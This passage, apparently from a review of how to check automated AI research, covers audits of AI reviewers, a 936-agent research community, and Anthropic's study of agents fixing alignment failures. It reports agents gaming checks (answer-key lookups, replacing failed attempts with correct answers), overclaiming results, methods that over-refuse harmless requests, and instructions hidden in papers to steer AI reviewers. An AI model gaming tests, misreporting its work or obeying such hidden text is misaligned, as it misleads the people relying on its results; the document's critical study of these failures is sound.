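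Luo and colleagues then asked another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to find the faults. For each fault, they prepared 200 projects, half with the fault and half without. The model judged every project twice, once from the paper alone and once from the paper, logs and code.

| Fault | Correct verdicts, paper alone | Correct verdicts, with logs and code | Faults found, with logs and code | False alarms, with logs and code |
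|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor benchmark choice | 57.5% | 72.5% | 87% | 42% |
| Leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% | 83% | 22% |
| Metric misuse | 49.0% | 73.5% | 76% | 29% |
| Selective reporting | 53.5% | 70.0% | 67% | 27% |

The leakage figures of 45.5% and 80.0% are the share of verdicts that were correct, not the share of leaks found. Guessing would get 50%, so the paper alone did not help the model detect leaks. With logs and code, the model found 83% of the leaks but also flagged 22% of the clean projects. If only one project in ten had a leak, about 70% of its warnings would be wrong, so a person would still have to check each one.

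The researchers edited many of the leakage and metric faults into the projects by hand, and these may have been easier or harder to spot than natural ones. They also added the logs and code at the same time, so it is unclear how much each helped. An agent that fabricates its logs might also defeat the method. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) reports that consistent fabrication is a weakness of automated auditors.

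Both systems date from 2025, and nobody appears to have repeated the four tests on newer ones, so the exact rates are probably out of date. But the selective reporting came from a design choice, and a newer model will not remove it if the system still shows test scores to the component that picks the experiment.

### Choosing a remedy

If the question is clear from the start, a fixed analysis plan is the best choice. In the simulation with real effects, it found more of them than any other method and needed no extra agent runs. Its weakness is that someone can quietly try the analysis before registering it. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) addresses this for studies in which a language model produces or labels the data. Anyone can run a released model as often as they like, so it proposes registering the analysis for a model that has not been released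 yet.

When the agent needs to explore, the simplest remedy is to hold back part of the data as a protected evaluation set and run the agent's chosen analysis on it once. The two parts of the data have to be independent. *BRIDGE* (2026) warns that scores come out too high when records from the same person or group appear in both.

Splitting gives up some data but detects effects about as often as replay. By a standard power calculation, testing employment on half of the participants would detect the smaller effect in the simulation about 50% of the time and the larger one about 86%. An agent that used the other half to choose the outcome would do a little worse, because it would sometimes pick one with no effect. The replay correction achieved 49% and 88%, but it needed 240 extra agent runs and several more assumptions. A loop should therefore split its data, and use replay only when the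 agent has already seen all of it or the dataset is too small to divide.

It is worth reporting every analysis tried, whichever of these methods a loop uses. *Vibe Econometrics and the Analysis Contract* (2026) points out that an AI-assisted search leaves no auditable record by default, so the provenance record has to include the analyses the agent abandoned. Researchers can also generate alternative analyses on purpose. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) describes a set of agents that rerun a published study with many analysis choices and count how often the result keeps its direction and stays significant.

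Comparing versions of an analysis shows whether a conclusion depends on one unusual choice, but it doesn't correct the p-value, because every version uses the same data, with the same chance variation. Miao and colleagues propose an m-value, which measures how extreme a result is among the analyses that agents might plausibly have reported. For Luna's immigration result, Gunsilius and colleagues calculated an m-value of 0.23 from 811 analyses, so the result was not unusually extreme. Yet the replays showed that Luna was more than twice as likely to choose that analysis when it looked favourable.

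## Checking by re-execution, replication and review

Replaying an agent shows whether its choice of analysis depended on the data, but not whether the finished result is right. To check the result, someone can rerun the same code, write new code from the description, repeat the study on new data, or review the report. People often call all of these "replication", but each misses errors that another would find.

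| Check | Errors it can reveal | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Re-execution: run the same code again | Invented or miscopied numbers, missing files, undisclosed settings | Bugs, which run again too |
| Replication with new code, written from the description | Bugs, and steps that the description leaves out or gets wrong | Faults in the data, which both versions share |
| Replication with new data | Luck, and changes that suit only the old data | Bugs that have the same effect on any data |
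| Review: read the report | Missing controls, unfair comparisons, conclusions that go too far | Anything the report doesn't mention |

Suppose the code for the cap on weight updates has the bug from the first example, which leaves half of the layers uncapped. Running it again still gives 0.977. A colleague who writes new code from the description caps every layer and gets, say, 0.974. The difference could come from the bug or from a mistake by the colleague, so someone still has to compare the two programs. Matching numbers would have been good evidence that both were correct, because two people who work separately seldom make the same mistake, though two copies of the same language model might.

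Even re-execution needs a tolerance, because scores in a loop like Karpathy's depend partly on the processor. The checker should use the same type of processor and the same seed, measure how much the score still varies between runs, and investigate any difference from the reported score that exceeds this variation.

### Agents that rerun published code

Getting someone else's research code to run can take hours. In some fields, more than half of computational results fail to reproduce even with the original code and data, according to *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026).

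Agents are now good at re-running a paper's code when the code works. CORE-Bench gives an agent the code and data from a published paper and asks questions that the agent should answer by running the code. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on a corrected version with 39 tasks. The best agent completed all 39, and several others completed 38. On 19 further tasks, mostly from engineering and physics, two of 12 agents got everything right. Stronger models have come out since, so the test is now too easy to rank the leading agents.

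The researchers corrected the benchmark because 15 of the original 45 tasks contained errors and 20 allowed shortcuts. An agent could sometimes read the answer from a results file or a finished document that came with the project and report the right number without running anything. Anyone who uses an agent for re-execution should therefore delete the saved outputs first.

The software around the model also affects the results, as GPT-5.4 completed 95% of the tasks in one agent program and 51% in another. Of 56 failures that Nadgir and colleagues classified, 18 came from computing the wrong quantity. This kind of failure could do the most harm in a research loop because the resulting number looks like evidence against a sound result.

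Agents were also poor judges of their own success. They passed 93% of the tasks in repeated runs but gave an average confidence of 32%. Their confidence was no better than guessing at separating right answers from wrong ones, so a loop can't use it to decide which re-executions a person should look at. Even so, in a small randomised trial with 20 papers, working with an agent more than halved the time a reproduction took.

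CORE-Bench takes its tasks from a website whose projects have already been confirmed to run, so a score near 100% doesn't mean an agent can rerun typical research code. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) adds that such benchmarks test whether an agent can rerun an analysis, but don't test the choices that turned a question into that analysis.

Harder benchmarks don't give agents the code. *NatureBench* (2026) describes several, including PaperBench, in which agents rebuild machine-learning papers from scratch and graders follow rubrics that draw on advice from the papers' authors. In FIRE-Bench, agents get a high-level question and try to rediscover a known finding. A perfect CORE-Bench score is weak evidence of skill at either task, because rerunning code doesn't require an agent to interpret a vague description.

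### What reviewers can find by reading

In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) measured how many errors AI reviewers catch by planting 357 errors in 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The errors ranged from subtle to blatant, and included misreporting a cited paper, changing a number or an equation, and more general errors such as an abstract that contradicted the results. Each altered copy contained at most four planted errors. The reviewers also saw clean copies, so the researchers could count false alarms.

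The table gives the share of errors that some of the reviewers found in the astrophysics papers. SKEPTHICAL, the researchers' own system, combines models from three companies, checks equations with algebra software, runs code to check numbers, and retrieves the cited papers.

| Reviewer | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, one-sentence prompt | 9% | 56% | 33% | 49% | 37% |
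| Claude Opus 4.7, detailed prompt | 21% | 79% | 55% | 58% | 53% |
| The same model and prompt, with tools | 27% | 91% | 71% | 56% | 61% |
| GPT-5.5, detailed prompt | 18% | 80% | 76% | 73% | 61% |
| SKEPTHICAL | 47% | 80% | 74% | 82% | 71% |

A better prompt raised Claude's total by 16 points at almost no cost. Tools helped mainly with errors in numbers and mathematics, where the agent could run a calculation, and didn't help with general errors. The choice of model mattered even more. With the one-sentence prompt, GPT-5.5 found 61% of the errors and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 12%.

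SKEPTHICAL's large lead in finding citation errors disappeared in the machine-learning papers, where it found 53% of them and three other reviewers found 58% to 60%. Zubeldia and colleagues suggest that the models already knew that literature, which would make retrieval less useful. Most systems had false-alarm rates below 10%. Language models planted the errors, all of which can be located in the text, so real mistakes may be harder to find.

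Nam and colleagues used AI reviewers to judge their research agent, ScientistTwo, and report that one of them, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, accepted 72% of the agent's papers. In the astrophysics test, the same reviewer found 41% of the planted errors, so papers it accepts can still contain quite a few mistakes.

Reading can still produce useful criticism. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, compared reviews by Claude Opus 4.8 with 134 reviews by well-paid experts. A model from another company preferred the AI reviews on every measure, and former journal editors who judged a sample also preferred them. The AI reviews contained incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate. But the study did not test whether the reviews led to better papers, and even a clear, accurate and thorough review can miss a bug that isn't visible in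 the paper.

### The 936-agent society

*A Society of AI Scientists*, published by Rehaan Ahmad, Samuel Schmidgall and colleagues in November 2026, reports the largest trial of agents checking one another. Ahmad and Schmidgall work at alphaXiv, which runs a website for discussing scientific papers. Maier's *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (2026) describes the trial in detail.

For twelve weeks, 936 agents shared a server for papers and a chat workspace. The project grew from one laboratory to five and finally to 35. People in each laboratory supplied hardware, budgets and topics, but were not supposed to write code, fix bugs or edit papers. About two-thirds of the agents ran on Claude models. The agents wrote 936 studies and about 9,500 chat messages in 229 rooms they had created. Most experiments trained or tested small language models with public weights, so others could check the results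 by running code.

The agents kept a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers to the output files they came from. Agents that audited headline findings recomputed them from these files and reproduced every claim they tested. Twenty of the first laboratory's 62 agents publicly corrected one of their own claims before publishing it. The community gave negative results as much credit as positive ones, and only 23% of the studies reported support for their main hypothesis.

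#### The agents' journal

In the final week, one laboratory founded the Journal of Agent Research. Its referees read only the text and produced 1,408 reviews for $52.65, about 4 cents each.

When the money for referees temporarily ran out, the agent editing the journal read the code of three waiting submissions instead. Within 15 minutes it found a serious problem in each. One answer-checking program looked up answers in the answer key, one prompt gave the model the functions it was supposed to discover, and one script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. Less than two minutes after the editor posted a warning, another agent checked its own submission, found leaked answers and withdrew it. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

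A test of the text-only referees used 16 drafts with a known flaw and a corrected version of each. The referees caught the flaw in 11 of the drafts but raised the same objection to 10 of the corrected versions, which disclosed the limitation. The editor concluded that such referees "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one". With only 16 pairs, the true difference between the two rates could be larger. Still, an editor who rejected every paper that drew this objection would have rejected most of the corrected versions.

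#### Turning criticisms into tests

A guest editor then turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the data submitted with the papers.

| Criticism | Tested | Overturned the headline conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Major | 156 | 77 (49%) |
| Minor | 120 | 24 (20%) |

These figures count criticisms, several of which may concern the same paper, so they don't show that half of the papers were wrong. They also can't be compared directly with the 11 of 16, which is the share of flaws that referees found rather than the share of criticisms that held up. The scripts could also contain mistakes.

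Still, the results suggest using a text-only referee to find things to test, since it takes few resources to run. Its major criticisms were well worth testing, but acting on them without a test would have been a mistake about half the time. Minor criticisms are also worth testing if the test takes only a few minutes, since one in five changed the main conclusion.

#### Mistakes in interpretation

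The agents were worse at interpreting their results. Of 552 abstracts that reported a null result, 68% presented a non-significant result as proof of no effect. A small experiment can easily miss a real effect. With three seeds for each version and a standard deviation of 0.002, for example, a standard test would miss a true gain of 0.003 from the cap more than half the time. Re-execution doesn't catch this mistake because the number is correct.

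The journal flagged exaggerated claims in about three-quarters of its submissions. Some agents also mistook technical faults for discoveries. In one case, agents plotted thousands of errors from an overloaded service as a "collapse" of self-improvement.

The researchers compared 202 of the agents' studies with human papers from the same months, using two Gemini models as judges. On a 10-point scale, the agents' papers scored 2 points higher for experimental rigour and 0.4 lower for novelty. The overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured procedure for replication. The judges read only the text, and in a separate check, all 21 setups for text-only judges failed a simple test that used text with its words scrambled. The scores for rigour are therefore weaker evidence than the scripts.

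A comparison on continual learning, in which a model must learn new tasks without forgetting old ones, used more specific criteria. Of the human-written papers from leading conferences, 76% proposed a fix that beat the strongest baseline, compared with 11% of the agents' studies. The agents mostly diagnosed problems in test setups they had built themselves. Selection explains some of this gap, since the conferences had already rejected many human papers.

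#### What outsiders can and can't check

Torres (2026) notes in *No. 036* that the researchers released the full archive of papers, code, reviews and chat logs. Outsiders can therefore repeat the audits and rerun many of the experiments.

The ledger is limited, however, because recomputing a number from a saved output file doesn't test the experiment that produced the file. For example, the program that looked up answers in the answer key would have left files that matched its paper. Outsiders also can't rerun the community under the same conditions, because most of its agents relied on models whose weights are not public. The archive records a single twelve-week run, so nobody knows how much the agents' habits would differ in another run.

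Even so, this release is far better than publishing an audit without its evidence. *The future of replications and peer review in the age of AI* (Kelkar, 2026) describes an anonymous post in which two agents tried to replicate analyses by the economists Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman, and a third agent checked the results. The post reported problems but included no data or code, so readers could not tell whether the economists or the agents had made the mistakes.

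### Why similar reviewers miss the same errors

Adding reviewers helps most when they make different mistakes. Suppose each of two reviewers misses 30% of serious flaws. If their mistakes are independent, 9% of these flaws get past both. If they always miss the same flaws, the figure stays at 30%.

Models from the same family tend to share training data and methods, so the same misunderstanding can lead one to write a bug and another to accept it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) shows this with models that grade each other's answers. Judges marked wrong answers as right when they would have made the same mistakes, so they overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company.

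Models from different companies share errors too. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. Kohli then calculated how many independent judges would carry as much information as the panel:

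effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) · φ)

Here *k* is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones. The measured φ was 0.39, so nine judges provided 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, effective votes. Adding more judges would help little, because the formula can't exceed 1/φ, or about 2.6, for a panel of any size. With the same correlation, the two reviewers in the earlier example would both miss a flaw about 17% of the time.

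The panel got 72.0% right, and its best member got 71.8%. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, while nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. Some of these apparent errors may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences, and judging sentences is much simpler than reviewing research, so the figure of 2.2 may not carry over. Unanimous answers were right only 91% of the time, and this warning about unanimous panels probably does carry over.

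#### What a mixed panel recovers

A panel of different models can correct mistakes that only one of them makes. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) explains that averaging across judges reduces mistakes that differ between them, but not mistakes they all make. In the planted-error test, SKEPTHICAL's mixed panel found 82% of the general errors in astrophysics papers, compared with 73% for the best single model. The difference was not statistically significant, and on machine-learning papers the two tied at 84%.

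Changing the type of model may not be enough to avoid shared errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, which return probabilities for fixed answers instead of writing text, and found that the two types' errors were still correlated. Giving an agent the role of reviewer has a similar weakness. Torres describes a protein-design team that found a separate reviewing agent helpful but not reliable, because the agents shared assumptions.

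Asking models related questions and looking for contradictions can reveal some shared errors without an answer key. But *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that this method misses shared mistakes that the models apply consistently, because they produce no contradictions. Running the code is a better check than asking another model of any kind, because the output doesn't depend on how a model reads the paper.

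#### Estimating what every reviewer missed

The overlap between reviewers can give a rough idea of what they all missed. In an invented example from *Multi-Agent Screening* (2026), three AI reviewers pick 200 of 1,000 papers as worth accepting, and human experts agree on 120 of them. This 60% success rate doesn't show how many good papers are among the other 800.

Among the good papers that the third reviewer did not pick, the first reviewer alone found 30, the second alone found 30, and both found the same 6. The first reviewer therefore found 6 of the second's 36, or one-sixth. If the first reviewer found one-sixth of all such papers, its 36 papers imply a total of 216. The two reviewers found 66 of them, so they missed 150.

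This calculation assumes the reviewers choose independently. If they tend to like the same papers, the number missed is at least 150, and the panel found at most 120 of 270 good papers, or 44%. The same arithmetic works for flaws that reviewers find in a program. Checking a random sample of the items nobody flagged is more reliable, since it doesn't depend on how the reviewers' choices are related.

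### What else sways AI reviewers

Many AI reviewers are lenient. *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (Keuper, 2025) found that many models accepted over 95% of the papers they reviewed from submissions to the machine-learning conference ICLR. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* reports that the reviewer built into The AI Scientist accepted 52% of the 2025 papers that the conference had rejected. The equivalent figure for human reviewers in an earlier experiment was 17%, but they also rejected many more good papers, so both had a balanced accuracy of 66%. False acceptances are the bigger problem for a research loop, because it can write many papers and keep the ones that pass.

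Newer models differ widely as reviewers. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026) had six AI reviewers rate 150 submissions to ICLR 2027. Claude Haiku 5.5 rated 7% of them as weak accept or better, while a decision model called Jev rated 99% that highly. The reviewers also disagreed about which papers were best, with rank correlations between 0.15 and 0.66. A fixed acceptance threshold therefore means little unless someone has calibrated it for the particular reviewer.

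Leysen and colleagues then changed only the paper's statement about its use of AI. Saying that AI had helped with writing, code or research made no significant difference to the ratings. All six reviewers gave lower average ratings when the statement said AI had done all the work, and three gave significantly lower ratings when it said an AI agent had planned and run the experiments.

This seems to conflict with *LLM-REVal* (2025), in which AI reviewers gave higher scores to papers written by language models. Both can be true if reviewers like the way models write but mark a paper down when its AI authorship is disclosed. People who compared the 15 pairs in which the AI reviewers' scores most favoured the AI-written paper preferred the human-written paper in 57% of comparisons and the AI-written one in 33%. Because these were the most extreme pairs, people and AI reviewers probably disagree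 less over typical papers.

Author details can also affect a review. *Justice in Judgment* (2025) cites an audit in which identical papers were more likely to be rejected when they named a less prestigious institution. Leysen and colleagues mention another audit that did not find this effect. A loop can avoid bias from names, institutions and AI-use statements by removing them before the review and restoring them for publication.

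Removing labels won't make a reviewer good at judging ideas. In a survey reported in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026), 6,749 scientists rated AI-generated ideas based on their own papers. Automated evaluators agreed only weakly with the scientists. A small model trained on the scientists' ratings did better, so some of this judgement may be learnable.

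AI feedback can also influence human reviewers. *Prestige over merit* (2025) notes that 27% of reviewers in a trial at ICLR 2025 updated their reviews after receiving AI feedback. Asking for a human opinion before showing the AI review helps keep that opinion independent.

#### Instructions hidden in papers

Some authors have tried to steer AI reviewers by hiding instructions in their papers. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) describes a preprint in which a figure contained a request for a "balanced but ultimately good review", written in tiny letters that matched the colour of the graph. Nick Brown, a researcher who looks for problems in papers, found it by searching the file for the word "ignore". The publisher Taylor & Francis retracted another paper in November 2026 because it contained similar instructions.

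Keuper found that very simple instructions hidden in a manuscript could raise acceptance by some 2025 models to as much as 100%. But in a small test in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025), hidden instructions had no effect when the user explicitly asked for criticism.

A research loop has more places to hide such text, because a reviewing agent may also read code comments, logs and data files. One defence is to convert each page to an image, extract the text that a person could read, and compare it with the text in the file. For code, the reviewer can run a copy without comments. These measures won't catch a visible argument that makes the result look better than it is. Testing the claim is more useful in that case than another reading.

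### The AI Scientist's accepted paper

The AI Scientist is the best-known case of an automated system passing human peer review. Its developers submitted three of its papers to a workshop at ICLR 2025, with the organisers' permission. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions came from AI but not which ones. One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6, enough for acceptance, and ranked in the top 45%. The developers then withdrew it, as agreed beforehand. *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025) lists the two rejected papers, which were about mislabelled training data and pest detection.

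The acceptance was an achievement for 2025, because it shows that a system could write, without human edits, a paper that human reviewers considered good enough for this workshop. But the workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. If each of the three papers had been as good as an average submission, about two would have been accepted. Even if each had only a 30% chance, the chance that at least one was accepted would have been about two-thirds.

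People also chose the most promising outputs at each stage, partly by whether the code correctly implemented the idea and ran without errors. The system therefore did not have to pass this check by itself, and its unfiltered papers probably had a lower success rate. The developers also reviewed all three papers and concluded that one met the workshop's standard and none met the main conference's.

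Peer review also did not test most of what a user of the result would need to know. The accepted paper reported a negative result, which suited a workshop on ideas that had not worked. Reviewers could judge from the text whether the paper was interesting and well argued, but someone would have to read the code and rerun the experiment to find out whether the method itself failed or a bug caused the failure.

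## Testing results outside the loop that produced them

A method can pass re-execution and review and still work only on the benchmark where the loop found it. Chen, Wen and Kirchner report an example in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, published by Anthropic in August 2026. Their agents looked for a way to train a small language model to ignore prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in the text a model is processing. On the single benchmark used to score the agents, the winning method closed 70.9% of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, it closed 2.0% and −11.9% of the gap, where the negative figure means that training made the model worse.

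The researchers retrained the model from the method's code before this comparison, so one lucky training run is unlikely to explain the result. The method had adapted the model to one benchmark's style of attack.

Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model comply with harmful requests. Three teams of agents each improved their scores on the benchmark they were working on, but the average change was close to zero on the measures a team had not seen. Part of the reason is that a model can do well on a benchmark of harmful requests by refusing everything. On one benchmark, methods that made the model refuse too many harmless requests closed 80.1% of the gap, while the other methods closed 28.6%. The worst of these models answered only 6% of harmless requests.

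### Five tests, from fresh data to actual use

The table lists five tests in rough order of cost, using the cap on weight updates as the example.

| Test | Example for the cap | What failure would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh data from the same source | New web pages | The gain was luck, or the search had fitted the old pages |
| A different dataset | Program code | The gain depends on something particular to web text |
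| A larger model | Ten times as many parameters | Larger models don't have the problem, or need different settings |
| A different kind of measurement | Answering questions instead of predicting text | The score improved without the ability it stood for |
| Actual use | Training a model that people will rely on | Other improvements already provide the gain, or the cap has a cost nobody measured |

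If the gain disappears on fresh data, little remains of the finding, but failing a later test usually only narrows the claim. A cap that helps only on web text is still useful for training on web text, so the loop should report where the gain stopped.

Failure on a larger model is hard to interpret because the best cap size may change with model size. Both versions therefore need an equal tuning budget on the larger model too.

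A loop can include some of these tests in its adoption rule. Evidence-Gated Research, for example, requires a gain in every declared environment. Testing on larger models or in actual use normally takes too many resources to be included. Any test stops being an outside test once the loop uses its results to choose between candidates.

### Anthropic's study of ten alignment failures

In their main study, Chen and colleagues scored each method on three to five benchmarks at once, which made specialising less rewarding. They studied ten alignment failures, or ways a model can behave badly: sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong), jailbreaks, prompt injection, power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violation, reward hacking and concealing uncertainty. The methods were meant to fix these failures in open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters.

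For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent described its method in writing before seeing any result, then trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor. The agent could not copy the behaviour of a stronger model. A separate evaluator calculated the share of the gap that the method closed on each benchmark and took the geometric mean of these shares, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of their product. Closing 80%, 50% and 20% of the gaps gives an overall score of 43%, and a method that leaves any benchmark unimproved scores zero.

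According to Anthropic's summary, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, with the lowest figure for sycophancy. Each of these figures is the highest of roughly 150 noisy scores that the search was trying to raise, so they are probably too high, and the tests outside the search are better evidence.

#### New benchmarks and larger models

For each failure, the researchers hid one benchmark from the agents. The top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on all ten hidden benchmarks. If a useless method were equally likely to raise or lower each score, it would do this about once in 1,000 tries. The result is strong evidence that the methods have an effect beyond the benchmarks they were built for, although an untrained model is easy to beat.

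Some hidden benchmarks were also closer to the originals than others. For power seeking, the researchers used unseen games from a benchmark the agents had already optimised for. The privacy test covered a new regulation but also came from a familiar benchmark. Both tests come close to using fresh data from the same source. The prompt-injection test was more demanding because it moved the attacks into a setting where the model uses software tools.

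Next, the researchers applied the methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, including one 4.5 times as large for deception. The gains on the hidden benchmarks persisted. The methods therefore don't depend on the quirks of one small model, but none of the larger models had more than about 33 billion parameters.

The test on the larger model also has a selection problem. The researchers had picked the leading method that scored best on the hidden benchmark, then used the same benchmark for this test. A method that happened to suit those questions could keep its advantage on the larger model.

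#### Multi-turn audits

The audits avoid this problem because nobody used them to choose a method in the main study. The audits used Petri, a tool in which one language model invents a scenario and talks to the model under test. Each conversation lasted one, three or five turns, and a judge then rated the worst behaviour in it from 1 (safe) to 10. The selected methods reduced bad behaviour for almost every failure and conversation length, on both small and larger models.

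For two failures, Chen and colleagues also audited methods from lower on the leaderboard. The table gives the ratings for three-turn conversations.

| Method | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Bottom of the leaderboard | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

The deception result is much weaker in the audit than on the benchmarks. The winning method closed 82% of the benchmark gap, but its audit rating moved only 28% of the way from 7.5 to the best possible rating of 1. For prompt injection, the equivalent figure was 86%. The percentages are only roughly comparable because the two scales measure different things, but anyone who saw only the benchmarks would have thought deception was nearly solved.

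The winners also did little or no better than methods from the middle of the leaderboard. Later changes may have improved benchmark scores more than the underlying behaviour. Chen and colleagues tested four methods for each of two failures, so they can't rule out real gains that were too small to detect.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 both ran the conversations and judged them, so it may have failed to provoke the kinds of behaviour that it also fails to recognise. Anthropic has also warned that models can often tell when they are being tested, though this is probably a bigger concern for frontier models than for one with 2 billion parameters.

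#### What the methods cost in ability

Each method also had to pass a check on general knowledge, mathematics and following instructions. Anthropic writes in its summary that the fixes worked "without degrading capabilities", which overstates the evidence. Scores for following instructions fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. All ten still passed because, with only 200 prompts, the check rejects a method only if its score drops by more than about 11 to 13 points. Any single drop could be noise, but drops in all ten are hard to explain that way.

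#### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety research, who could spend up to eight hours on each idea. The ideas covered seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven.

The people never saw a score, so they could not revise their ideas, while the agents tried about 150 methods. Feedback matters a great deal under this scoring rule because failing to improve even one benchmark reduces the total to zero. For three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the ability check.

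For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap, while six researchers' proposals closed 20% on average. Anthropic also says that the agents' best method did 20% better than the best human proposal, which would put that proposal somewhere between 60% and 70%. The two methods shared a core idea, training the model to give the same answer under pressure as without it. The agents had a chance to refine this idea, which could explain much of the remaining difference.

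The comparison supports using agents to try many methods quickly, at about $4 an hour for the model versus $150 for a researcher. To find out whether agents have better ideas than people, someone would have to give people the same feedback the agents got.

#### A trial closer to actual use

Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version had closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

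This was the closest the study came to actual use, and it went better than Anthropic's April trial, where a method from the weak-to-strong study made no measurable difference to a production model. But the 65% was measured with Petri, whose score the agent was now optimising, so it is a result on development data. Nobody tested whether the improvement would survive extensive further training.

Two other runs show how optimising for an audit score can go wrong. Teams of agents spent a week improving open models with 32 and 72 billion parameters, again using Petri as the score. On the smaller model, the best acceptable submission scored 21.6 on a combined safety scale. Another reached 48.0 but refused more harmless requests, so the evaluator rejected it under a check the researchers had added in advance. Without that check, the loop would have adopted the less helpful model as a large safety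 improvement.

### The Kosmos audit and its random genes

Anthropic's researchers could create new tests whenever they needed them, but a loop in biology may have only one suitable dataset. Kosmos, a system from Edison Scientific, takes a dataset and an open-ended goal and spends up to 12 hours analysing the data, searching the literature and forming hypotheses. Its report links each statement to code or a paper.

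Independent scientists judged 79.4% of these statements accurate, according to *Kosmos* (2025). If a conclusion depends on five statements and their errors are independent, all five will be right about a third of the time. An accurate statement can still be uninformative, for example if it reports a correlation that most other genes would show too.

Nusrat and Nusrat (2025), in *When AI Does Science*, tested Kosmos for this problem in radiation biology. They rebuilt the analyses for three of its hypotheses, one of which concerned two separate genes. They then repeated each analysis with thousands of random genes or sets of genes to build a null model, which simulates what the analysis finds when the chosen genes are not special, and compared the original result with it. An ordinary p-value is a weaker check here, because many genes rise and fall together and even a random one may be related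 to the outcome.

| Kosmos hypothesis | Data | Result | Random choices that did at least as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five DNA-repair genes predict the response of p53, a protein that reacts to DNA damage | 4 cell lines | Correlation −0.40 | 75.6% |
| The gene OGT predicts how strongly radiation suppresses one group of genes | 16 breast cancer cell lines | Correlation 0.23 | 34.1% |
| The gene CDO1 predicts how strongly radiation activates another group | The same 16 | Correlation 0.70 | 0.39% |
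| A 12-gene score predicts the return of prostate cancer after treatment | 248 patients | Concordance 0.613 | 1.7% |
| The same score | The same patients | Hazard ratio 2.46 | 37.4% |

Concordance measures how well the score ranks patients by how soon their cancer returns, and random guessing gives 0.5. The hazard ratio is the factor by which the risk increases for each extra unit of the score.

Nusrat and Nusrat concluded that the p53 hypothesis was false, CDO1 was a well-supported discovery and the 12-gene score was uncertain. OGT did no better than many random genes.

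The p53 verdict is a little too strong. Four cell lines can be ranked in only 24 ways, so even a perfect ranking in either direction would have a p-value of 2/24, or 0.083. The data could not have established the hypothesis at the usual 5% level, and they can't refute it either. Kosmos was wrong to present such weak evidence as an interesting discovery.

The support for CDO1 is also weaker than it looks. If the dataset covers 20,000 genes, about 80 would match or beat its correlation. The null model treats CDO1 as a gene that Kosmos named in advance, but Kosmos had already analysed these cell lines. It also drew on the literature, so it may not have chosen the gene for its correlation alone. Testing the correlation in new cell lines would avoid the question of how Kosmos chose the gene.

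The hazard ratio for the 12-gene score had an ordinary p-value of 0.007, but more than a third of the random scores in the null model had a ratio at least as extreme. Concordance is the fairer comparison because the hazard ratio depends partly on how much a score varies between patients. The 12-gene score did better than about 98% of random scores on concordance, but it still needs testing on other patients.

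Nusrat and Nusrat acknowledge that they used the same datasets as Kosmos and ran no laboratory experiments. Their audit could therefore expose results no better than chance but could not confirm the rest.

Nobody appears to have published another independent audit of Kosmos since. Edison Scientific announced seven discoveries made with the system. Digital Watch's *AI Scientist Kosmos links every conclusion to code and citations* says three matched known results, four were new hypotheses, and several were undergoing laboratory tests. Matching a result that Kosmos could not have read is good evidence of ability, but seven selected successes don't show how many of its other findings are false.

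A different system, OpenScientist, passed a more relevant test. It built a model that predicts survival from blood proteins, and the model also worked on a held-out group of patients, according to Frontier's *An open agentic AI co-scientist for clinical and biomedical discovery* (2026).

### When the outside test is a laboratory experiment

Testing CDO1 properly would mean growing new cell lines, irradiating them and measuring their genes. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, contrasts this kind of work with mathematics and program search, where a loop can check each candidate immediately and almost for free. In biomedicine, each test is slow, costly and only partly informative.

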